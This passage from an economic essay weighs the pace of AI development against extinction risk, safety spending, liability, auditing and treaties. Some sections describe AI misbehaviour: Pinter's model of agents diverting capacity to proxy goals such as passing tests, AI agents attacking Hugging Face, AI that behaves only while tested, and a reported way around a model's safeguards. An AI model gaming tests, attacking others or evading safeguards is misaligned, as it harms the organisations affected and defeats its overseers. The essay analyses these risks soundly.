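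Evidence on loneliness is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But people chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics of conversation, but no group went without a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether having one makes people lonelier.

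### What people tell pollsters

For *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. People could choose between keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and nine percent chose speed.

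The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable. About 5% wanted it as fast as possible. The institute campaigns against building such systems and in 2023 organised a call for a pause, so Gallup's poll is safer to rely on.

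Both polls have the usual weakness that people can choose an answer without giving anything up. Gallup's question mentions slower development but not what people would lose because of it. Someone who wants safety rules might change their mind if the rules delayed a treatment for their own illness by two years. The question also ties speed to safety rules, so we can't tell from it how many people would want AI to slow down if the rules stayed the same.

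People outside America are generally less worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025. In the typical country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares in the survey. Pew didn't ask about the pace of AI development, but the results suggest that American polls are a poor guide to world opinion.

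These surveys predate the events of 2026, including the company leaders' calls for a slowdown. November's midterm elections were a much larger test of American opinion, and Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) describes them as having swung partly on a backlash to the rapid AI buildout. Voting takes more effort than answering a poll, so it is stronger evidence of what people care about, but those who vote against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills rather than AI.

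### How both can be true

Perhaps people like current AI but worry about future AI. Someone can drive to work every day and still want a speed limit. People can choose whether to use today's chatbots, but Gallup asked about the pace of future development, which customers don't get to choose.

The people who use AI and the people who worry about it may also be partly different groups. In the Federal Reserve's most recent household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high-school education. A billion users are a minority of the world's population. But 80% of Americans choose rules over speed, and many of them must be users.

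A more troubling possibility is that people use AI partly because everyone else does. That was the pattern in the TikTok experiment, which also covered Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues made each student three offers, in the same sort of procedure as the one in *PRISM-X*, so that it paid to answer honestly. The mass switch-off would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. The figures below come from a later version of the study than the 2023 draft and are slightly lower. Each is an average for four weeks:

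| Offer to a student who uses the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off your account while everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Switch off your account when the other participants have had the same offer | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Switch off all participants' accounts, including yours | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Why would anyone want $55 to leave something they would pay $24 to abolish? Bursztyn and colleagues explain it with two different comparisons. Let a world without TikTok be worth 0 to a student. Being on TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −$24. Leaving alone would cost the student another $55, so being the only one without it is worth

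−$24 − $55 = −$79

The student stays because −$24 is better than −$79. On Instagram, the same sum gives −$6 for staying and −$53 for leaving alone.

These are averages, and students disagreed. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for the mass switch-off, but only 46% of Instagram users would. Students who didn't use TikTok disliked it even more. When *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) included these non-users, the average payment to switch TikTok off rose from $24 to $43.

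The sample wasn't typical of all users either. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in a study that might switch off their accounts. People strongly attached to TikTok may have dropped out at that point, which would make the platform look less popular than it is.

#### Is AI a trap too?

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on chatbots. The estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson and the bids in *PRISM-X* correspond to the first row of the table, and nobody has filled in the other two. The closest evidence is a survey question from Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that many consumers would like companies to release new versions of their products less often. The question was hypothetical, with no money at stake, and it didn't ask about AI models.

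I would guess that AI would turn out to be a trap for some uses but not others. A chatbot that helps you fix a boiler is just as useful to you whether or not your neighbours use chatbots. In that way it is like navigation apps, which students valued even when they considered everyone losing them.

Job applications are different. Suppose 100 people apply for one job and each spends an evening writing a letter. One of them uses a chatbot to write a better letter and gains an advantage. Soon all 100 use chatbots, each still has a 1 in 100 chance on average, and the employer can no longer learn much from the letters. An applicant who gave up the chatbot alone would be at a disadvantage, but they might all be glad if nobody had one, even though it saves each of them an evening.

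Scientists may be in a similar position, because many use AI without expecting it to improve their work. Students may be too, if their teachers mark them against classmates who use it.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can profit from this sort of trap by making life worse for people without its product, which raises demand. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so marks out people who don't have an iPhone. An AI company wouldn't need to do this deliberately. If employers start to expect the amount of work that people can do with AI, those who would rather not use it lose out anyway.

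### Who gains and who loses?

AI does very well if we judge it by what people choose. Enormous numbers of people use it and would want a good deal of money to stop. But estimates of consumer surplus leave out people who had no choice, such as a graduate who can't find a first job because an employer uses AI.

Welfare is harder to judge. The $97 billion a year that American users gained in 2024 is more than three times the $28 billion that Edlich and Slok think workers are losing. That comparison is encouraging but very rough, because the two studies used different methods and years. It also leaves out harms such as missing jobs, weaker learning and the risk of catastrophe, and benefits such as better forecasts and scientific discoveries. In addition, $4,800 matters much more to a low-paid worker than $98 a month does to a well-paid chatbot user.

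The gains and losses fall on different people. Consumers, shareholders and experienced workers whom AI makes more productive have gained. Young people starting office careers have probably lost, and low-paid workers may have. Stoller (2026), in *The rules of getting ahead are changing in the AI era*, reports that men are gaining more ground than women in jobs exposed to AI. It isn't clear whether using AI so little helps or hurts less educated workers. As Barr said in July, it leaves them better off if AI mostly replaces people and worse off if AI mostly assists people.

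Barr thinks much depends on competition between AI companies. If competition continues, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that small businesses can afford, but if a few companies win, most of the gains will go to their owners. So the competition that pushes companies to move fast also keeps their prices down, and a policy that weakened it could leave customers worse off even if it made AI safer.

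The third measure, what people would choose if they were informed and able to coordinate, fits the override claim best but has the least evidence behind it. The polls suggest that most Americans would choose a more cautious path together, but they don't measure how much people would give up for it. The TikTok experiment shows that heavy use doesn't rule out such a preference. A university could find out more fairly cheaply by asking students how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a term while their classmates kept them, and then how much they would want, or would pay, if everyone on the course gave them up too.

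## Would a slower pace be better for people?

Pollsters rarely mention the downside of caution. If AI will eventually save lives, a slower pace means that some people will die who would have lived under a faster one. Anyone who thinks a slower pace would be better has to take those deaths into account.

### The price of a year

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or roughly 60 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would halve that number. A year's delay would then cost about 30 million lives, or 0.37% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Extinction would kill all of them. If we count only people alive today, and count every life equally, the delay is worth it when

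cut in extinction risk > 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, a year's delay would have to lower it to about 4.6% to be justified. If the whole industry copied Anthropic's six-week delay, about 3.5 million lives would be lost, and the risk would have to fall by only 0.04 percentage points.

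The answer changes a lot with what we count:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves deaths | 30 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.37 |
| AI prevents nearly all deaths | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.73 |
| AI prevents 5% of deaths | 3 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.04 |
| AI halves deaths, and we also count 8.2 billion future people | 30 million lives | 16.4 billion lives | 0.18 |
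| AI halves deaths, and we also count 82 billion future people | 30 million lives | 90.2 billion lives | 0.03 |
| AI halves deaths, and we count years of life | 450 million years | 328 billion years | 0.14 |

Counting future people lowers the threshold for delay, because extinction would prevent their lives, while those born after the delay lose nothing by it. But the case for caution doesn't depend on them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of distant generations alone, since doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

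The last row assumes that the people AI would save have 15 years left to live, compared with 40 for the average person, because most people who die are old. Counting years of life also gives some value to a delay that only postpones a disaster. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, delaying it by a year gives people an expected 820 million more years of life, which is more than the 450 million they lose from the delay.

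Smaller disasters give much less reason to wait. A year's delay would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed a billion people by at least 3 percentage points to be justified. Preventing a catastrophe that killed a million could never justify it, because the delay would cause 30 times as many deaths. So if AI really would halve deaths, the case for slowing the whole field depends almost entirely on the very worst outcomes.

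If a delay in AI development moves the whole schedule back by a year, just as many people miss out on new treatments, only later, even if hospitals take 20 years to adopt them. The delay does less harm if hospitals could use the time to catch up with treatments that AI has already made possible, or if specialised medical systems keep improving while companies slow down their general-purpose models.

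The hardest number to estimate is how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra research could reduce it greatly. But if careful companies stopped for a year while careless ones caught up, the risk could increase.

### Surgery now or later?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would lengthen the average life when

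(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true of any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

But a patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore calculates the best delay when safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
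|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is very fast, a short wait is enough. When it achieves almost nothing, waiting costs lives and buys little safety.

These delays are too short because Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real death rate of about 0.75%, the best delay in the same model is about 11 years instead of 8 months when the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Eleven years is probably too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the case for hurrying is still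 much weaker than it appears from the table.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the delay comes after AGI becomes available but before it is released. He expects researchers to learn much more about a dangerous system once they have it, so he assumes that risk falls very quickly in the first few months and then more and more slowly. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. The best plan is to shorten those five years if possible, then wait about nine months before releasing AGI, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

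On this view, companies could be right to hurry now, as long as they pause just before the end. Pausing would be hardest then, because the prize would be closest and a rival might be only weeks behind. Bostrom suggests that company leaders or policymakers may be freer to choose that pause than to change how soon AGI arrives. The race models give little reason to expect that freedom without an agreement. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

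In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The paper counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom wrote in the comments on it that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct view, or the one he holds all things considered. He also notes that his 2003 work counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different result, that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

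People alive today disagree about timing too. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and should generally want superintelligence sooner than someone who is young and comfortable. This difference could affect the pace of development even if nobody cared about money. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. For instance, a 70-year-old investor who wants to live to 150 might accept a risk that their grandchildren would refuse.

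### How much risk is wealth worth?

AI might make people rich and healthy. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for these benefits.

In his simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile when

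yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

If the risk is 1%, the loss from it is 6% and the gain from carrying on is 10%, so people should carry on. If the risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and exceeds the 10% gain, so people should stop at once. Both risks are Jones's hypothetical figures, and nobody can measure the real risk well enough to tell whether it is 1% or 2%.

As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop even if the risk is 1%. When they reach that point depends on how quickly money loses its value:

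- If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), people should use AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times as rich, after running a 1-in-3 risk of extinction.
- If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years. They are then 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

In the second case, well-being has a ceiling. By Jones's figures, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way there, so even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh.

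Jones then considers a one-off risk when AI arrives, and compares a world with AI to one that never gets it and keeps growing at 2% a year. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| How fast money loses its value | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
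| Faster (each doubling adds half as much) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite wealth comes from simple arithmetic. If people otherwise stayed as they are, reaching the ceiling at once would be worth a 1-in-7 risk. Ordinary growth would give them half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 14, or about 7.1%.

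A second century of life can be worth about as much as the first, so the value of living longer isn't capped in the same way. Halving the death rate therefore raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones finds the results for log utility unappealing, and much of economics assumes that extra money loses value faster than log utility implies as people get richer. If so, medicine matters far more than growth. A company that builds AI to automate offices then has a much weaker case for risking everyone's lives than one whose AI would actually double how long people live.

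Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones considers a case where AI brings infinite wealth and each doubling of income adds half as much to well-being as the last. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. It rises because the model also counts the longer lives of everyone born later. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths would accept much less risk, and Jones says many people have this instinct.

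These figures compare AI with no AI at all, so they don't measure the risk people should take to get AI sooner. A patient might accept a 29% risk of dying rather than go without an operation, but would be foolish to accept it just to have the operation a month earlier. Jones adds that it may be best to delay AI for as long as the risk can still be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to allow for such pauses, but at first understated the case for them because of an error in the code. The corrected results, published in August 2025, show that some pause is best in some of the cases.

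### Spending money instead of time

There are ways to reduce risk besides delay. American regulators usually value a life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the US gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

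In the main example in *How Much Should We Spend*, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade, and unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. If people also value the lives of one future generation as large as today's population, the best amount is 29.5%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1%, but in about a third of the simulations it was nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

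These percentages look much too high by Jones's own rule of thumb. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The model seems to measure income over ten-year periods but the value of life over single years, which would overstate the benefit of safety spending relative to its cost by a factor of about ten.

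The more modest recommendation, to spend at least 1% of GDP, is easier to defend. It would cost about $850 per person a year. With a life valued at $10 million, a year of this spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.0085 percentage points. Ten years of spending would pay for itself if it cut a 1% risk by about a twelfth. Nobody knows whether the spending would reduce the risk that much, but a year's delay would need to reduce it by more than 40 times as much as a year of spending to be worthwhile.

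In an interview with Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That $310 billion is more than a fifth of the $1.4 trillion a year that Goldman Sachs expects to go into AI.

People might therefore be better off if AI development continued at about its current pace but with far more spending on safety. How far that spending could replace a slowdown depends on whether safety researchers are short of money or of time with the latest models. If they need months to study each model before the next one arrives, more money won't remove the need to slow down.

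### Trying AI in a few places first

Adopting AI gradually is also an option, between racing ahead and waiting. Suppose a new AI system would save each of 100 hospitals $1 million a year, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost every hospital using it $50 million. If all the hospitals install it now, they save $100 million in the first year but can expect to lose $500 million to the flaw. If five of them try it for a year first, any flaw has time to appear before the others install it. The other 95 give up $95 million in savings, but the expected loss falls to $25 million.

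*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while it is still learning about the risks. It finds that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. Waiting is particularly valuable when the damage would be hard to reverse, because adopters couldn't recover their losses by abandoning the technology later.

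Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A system that will soon be ten times as powerful can then do ten times as much harm, so it is more important to find its flaws before everyone depends on it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* presents a model in which companies adopt a new technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage they cause. In that model, one rule for every industry would help but generally wouldn't be enough to produce the best path of adoption. This makes sense if a flaw does less damage in an AI system that writes advertisements than in one that runs a power grid.

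The argument works best for harms that a trial would reveal, and much less well for an AI system that behaves during a trial but misbehaves once it has more power. If people learn about harms mainly by using a technology, waiting until everyone understands it could delay its use forever.

Uncertainty about the rules can also deprive people of useful products. Gans (2024), which studies the best rate of AI adoption when its harms are uncertain, cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended.

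### The case that markets are too slow

An economist could accept every argument for caution and still think markets develop most technologies too slowly. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

Suppose an AI project would cost $10 million and produce $100 million in benefits. If the company that pays for it would keep only $2 million of that, it won't go ahead, and the public loses a project worth $90 million more than it costs. People already get more value from chatbots than they pay for, which suggests that AI companies also keep only part of the benefit.

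Nordhaus's figure is a strong argument against assuming that a profitable technology must be moving too fast. But he estimated an average for the whole economy over about half a century, and AI might be different for at least two reasons.

AI companies also bear only part of the harm. Suppose a project would produce $100 million in benefits and $150 million in harm, so the public would be better off without it. A company that keeps 2% of the benefits and pays for 2% of the harm would lose $1 million, so it wouldn't build the project. If it pays for only 0.2% of the harm, it gains $1.7 million and will go ahead as long as the project costs less than that to build. A company can profit from a project that does more harm than good only if it pays for a smaller share of the harm than it keeps of the benefits.

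The other reason is competition between companies. If a company releases a model one month before a rival releases an equally good one, the public gets a model of that quality a month sooner, but the company may win customers who stay for years. Much of its reward is revenue that the rival would have earned, so the company can profit from spending far more on speed than the extra month is worth to the public. The enormous investment in AI suggests that at least the largest companies find the private reward large enough.

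Markets could develop some parts of AI too slowly and others too quickly. A cheap system that predicts floods in poor countries may help millions of people who can't pay for it, so companies have little reason to build it. A slightly better coding model may earn its developer a lot of money, mainly by taking customers from the second-best one. Slowing both down by the same amount would help with the second problem but make the first worse.

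### Too much AI in one industry, too little in another

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a November 2026 working paper by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that markets can err in both directions. Pinter studies the amount of AI that companies install rather than the speed at which they develop it. In his model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which can use it for productive work or divert it to something their owners don't want. For example, a programming agent might spend its time learning to pass tests instead of writing good software.

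Each agent pursues both its company's expected profit and a score from the unwanted task. This score is the sort of proxy that can lead a system away from what its designers value. The agent diverts capacity to that task until diverting a little more would lose as much in profit as it gained in score. Owners know this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

#### How prices can discourage diversion

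If agents everywhere divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI both make the remaining useful AI more profitable. An agent that cares about profit then gives up more profit by diverting capacity, so it diverts less than it otherwise would.

With the numbers in one of Pinter's examples, halving the amount of useful AI reduces output by about 13% but makes an extra unit of useful AI about 74% more valuable. The higher price creates an incentive to supply more useful AI, even if nobody notices the problem or passes a law.

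It requires the agent to care about profit. A company may train its agents only to complete tasks and pass tests, and such an agent would have no reason to respond to wages. The owner would still lose money and might replace the agent, but that is a different kind of discipline, and it works only if the owner can detect the loss.

#### How shared risk weakens it

In Pinter's model, diversion also endangers other companies, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The more capacity agents divert in total, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores. When agents expect a disaster, they find useful work less attractive and divert more capacity, which makes the disaster more likely.

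This feedback can give the same economy two very different stable outcomes. In an example where the disaster would destroy 99% of income, agents might divert about 3% of their capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect from each other. When each expects the others to divert little, profits seem safe and useful work pays. But if they expect a lot of diversion, they also expect to lose their profits, which leaves them only the score to pursue.

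#### When companies install too much or too little

A company that buys AI capacity considers how its own agent will use it, but not how the purchase affects everyone else. When all companies buy more, they bid up wages, which weakens price discipline. They also make the shared disaster more likely, which leads agents to divert more. In an economy with one industry, companies therefore buy too much. In one of Pinter's examples, people would be best off with 14% less AI than the market installs.

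When there are two industries, companies in one of them can install too little AI. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes the devices that run it. More AI in the device industry means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. AI agents in the software industry then have more to gain from useful work. In Pinter's example, agents in one industry divert 61% of their capacity and those in the other only 0.25%. Adding AI to the industry with less diversion reduces total diversion and makes people better off, but companies there buy too little because part of the benefit goes to others.

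In this example, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it applies to the badly behaved industry and worse off if it applies to the well-behaved one. Charging both still helps overall. Pinter tried 27 combinations of assumptions about the agents' scores, and expanding the well-behaved industry helped people in 25 of them. But the effect disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other, because scarcity then barely raises the price.

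In the one-industry model, Pinter also finds that people gain if all companies shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking what their agents do. Agents divert less, and companies lose almost no useful work. This alternative, too, could be better for people without being much slower.

#### Where the numbers come from

To find plausible values for the one-industry model, Pinter asked four AI models, including versions of Claude and GPT, for three assessments each. When the one-industry model uses their central answers, agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The model then has only one stable outcome, and the feedback from shared risk has little effect.

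This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the low diversion came mostly from the AI models' own estimates of how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. The AI models also proposed 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity real agents divert and how their choices change with prices and the way companies reward them.

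## Can law and institutions change the incentives?

In 1979, the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for players who signed their first contracts after 1 June that year. Established players could still play without one, and the last player to do so retired in 1997. A new player gave up little by wearing a helmet, because the other new players had to wear one too.

The AI industry has no governing body like a sports league, so governments, courts, insurers and treaties would have to change companies' incentives. They can make harm more expensive for the companies that cause it, let rivals see what each company is doing, or impose rules on all companies at once.

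### Making companies pay for harm

Both companies in the race example would have been careful if a catastrophe had cost them enough. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is meant to impose that cost.

Suppose a product might cause $200 billion of harm, and $1.5 billion of safety work would cut the chance from 3% to 1%. The work prevents an expected $4 billion of harm, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would do it. But if victims could trace the harm to the company only a quarter of the time, the work would save the company an expected $1 billion, and the company would skip it.

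Courts could try to correct this by making the company pay four times the harm whenever victims do trace it. That would be $800 billion, but the company could pay only the $250 billion it has. The safety work would then save it $1.25 billion, which still isn't enough.

Compulsory insurance helps with harms that one company can't afford. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more than that, all the country's reactor owners pay into a pool of roughly $16 billion, so each can lose money through another's carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants, and their insurer uses the institute's ratings when setting premiums. The pool limits what the owners owe, so the public would bear much of the cost of an accident that far exceeded it.

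AI companies already face some legal risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, and a ruling for them would give every developer a reason to contain its agents better. But liability can deter extinction only indirectly, by making companies more careful about smaller harms, because nobody could sue afterwards.

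A government could tax risky activity before an accident happens, but someone would first have to estimate the risk. In Pinter's model, taxing the wrong industry left people worse off.

### Letting rivals see

Companies can sometimes keep an agreement without any court, as long as they can see who breaks it. Suppose the two companies in the race example compete again with each generation of models. Each earns 48 a round while both are careful. A company that breaks the agreement earns 76 once, but then its rival goes fast too and each earns 30 from then on. If d is the chance of another round, keeping the agreement pays when

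48 ≥ 76 − 46d

which means that d must be at least 61%. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheat earns 76 twice, and d must be at least 78%. (Both figures ignore the chance that a catastrophe ends the contest.) Faster detection therefore makes cooperation easier. But if a company expects the next model to settle the race for good, d is close to zero, and it will cheat even if everybody is watching.

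*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the actual levels were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was complying, and the factories cut their pollution.

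AI companies could also pay into a common fund. This would answer part of Karpf's objection to the evaluators inside Anthropic, since their pay would no longer depend on Anthropic's investors, though they could still hope for a job there.

Auditors also can't investigate incidents they never hear about. LawAI argues that voluntary reports from AI companies haven't been enough and wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents and let officials investigate them.

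### Rules for a shared pasture

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had looked after such resources for centuries without an owner or government control. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource without one or the other.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily see how many cows that was. An official fined anyone who sent more. He kept half of each fine, so he had a good reason to count carefully.

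Ostrom found eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. They need some translation for AI:

| Ostrom's condition | What it might mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | The rules name the companies and computing power they cover |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | A company that creates more risk accepts stricter limits |
| People bound by the rules can help to change them | Companies have a say in safety standards |
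| Monitors are users or answer to them | Evaluators don't answer only to the company they inspect |
| Penalties start small and grow | A first breach brings a fine, and later ones a ban on releases |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A technical panel decides within days whether a model meets the standard |
| Governments let users organise | Companies can agree on safety limits without breaking competition law |
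| Large systems have several layers of rules | Company, national and international rules fit together |

The frontier companies are in one way well placed to cooperate, because there are few of them and they watch each other closely. But Törbel's villagers had two other reasons to cooperate that the companies may lack. They expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture, and no villager could gain control of all of it by secretly grazing an extra cow.

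Ostrom also left out cases in which the users could do major harm to outsiders. This matters for AI because outsiders bear most of the risk. Companies that satisfied all eight conditions might manage the race well for themselves and still run risks that the public would refuse. So Ostrom's work supports letting companies help write the rules, but not write them alone.

### How countries protected the ozone layer

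The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bound competing companies and countries at the same time. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in fridges and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

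The prospect of regulation changed what CFC producers did. DuPont, the largest producer, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986 as an agreement came closer, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A company with a good substitute could gain from a ban that also applied to its competitors.

The treaty also made staying out expensive, because members stopped trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. Suppose a country would save $1 billion by staying out, but would lose $3 billion in trade if all its trading partners joined. It does better to join once members account for more than a third of that trade, and joining puts more pressure on the rest. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the costs. China and India joined soon afterwards.

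AI differs from CFCs in several ways that make a treaty harder:

- Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official estimate that cutting CFCs would bring the US benefits of about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, even if it acted alone. It was never in a prisoner's dilemma. The American government doesn't believe this about slowing AI.
- CFCs gave no country a military advantage.
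- Scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas had risen, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer can make the most advanced AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. This similarity is encouraging because countries that agreed on limits could refuse to sell chips to those that didn't, though China is trying hard to make its own.

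### Two models withdrawn in an evening

A state can restrict AI models quickly. At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, and that the order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that night.

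The order lasted 18 days. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the government lifted it on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

The order is strong evidence that a government can stop an AI company. The government needed no new law, and Anthropic obeyed although it disagreed and had hundreds of millions of users. But the order applied only to using two models, not to training new ones, and Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their own.

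A government that can block unsafe AI models may also block models that pose little risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could do without any trick. If Anthropic was right, the public lost two useful models for 18 days with almost no gain in safety. The company added that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

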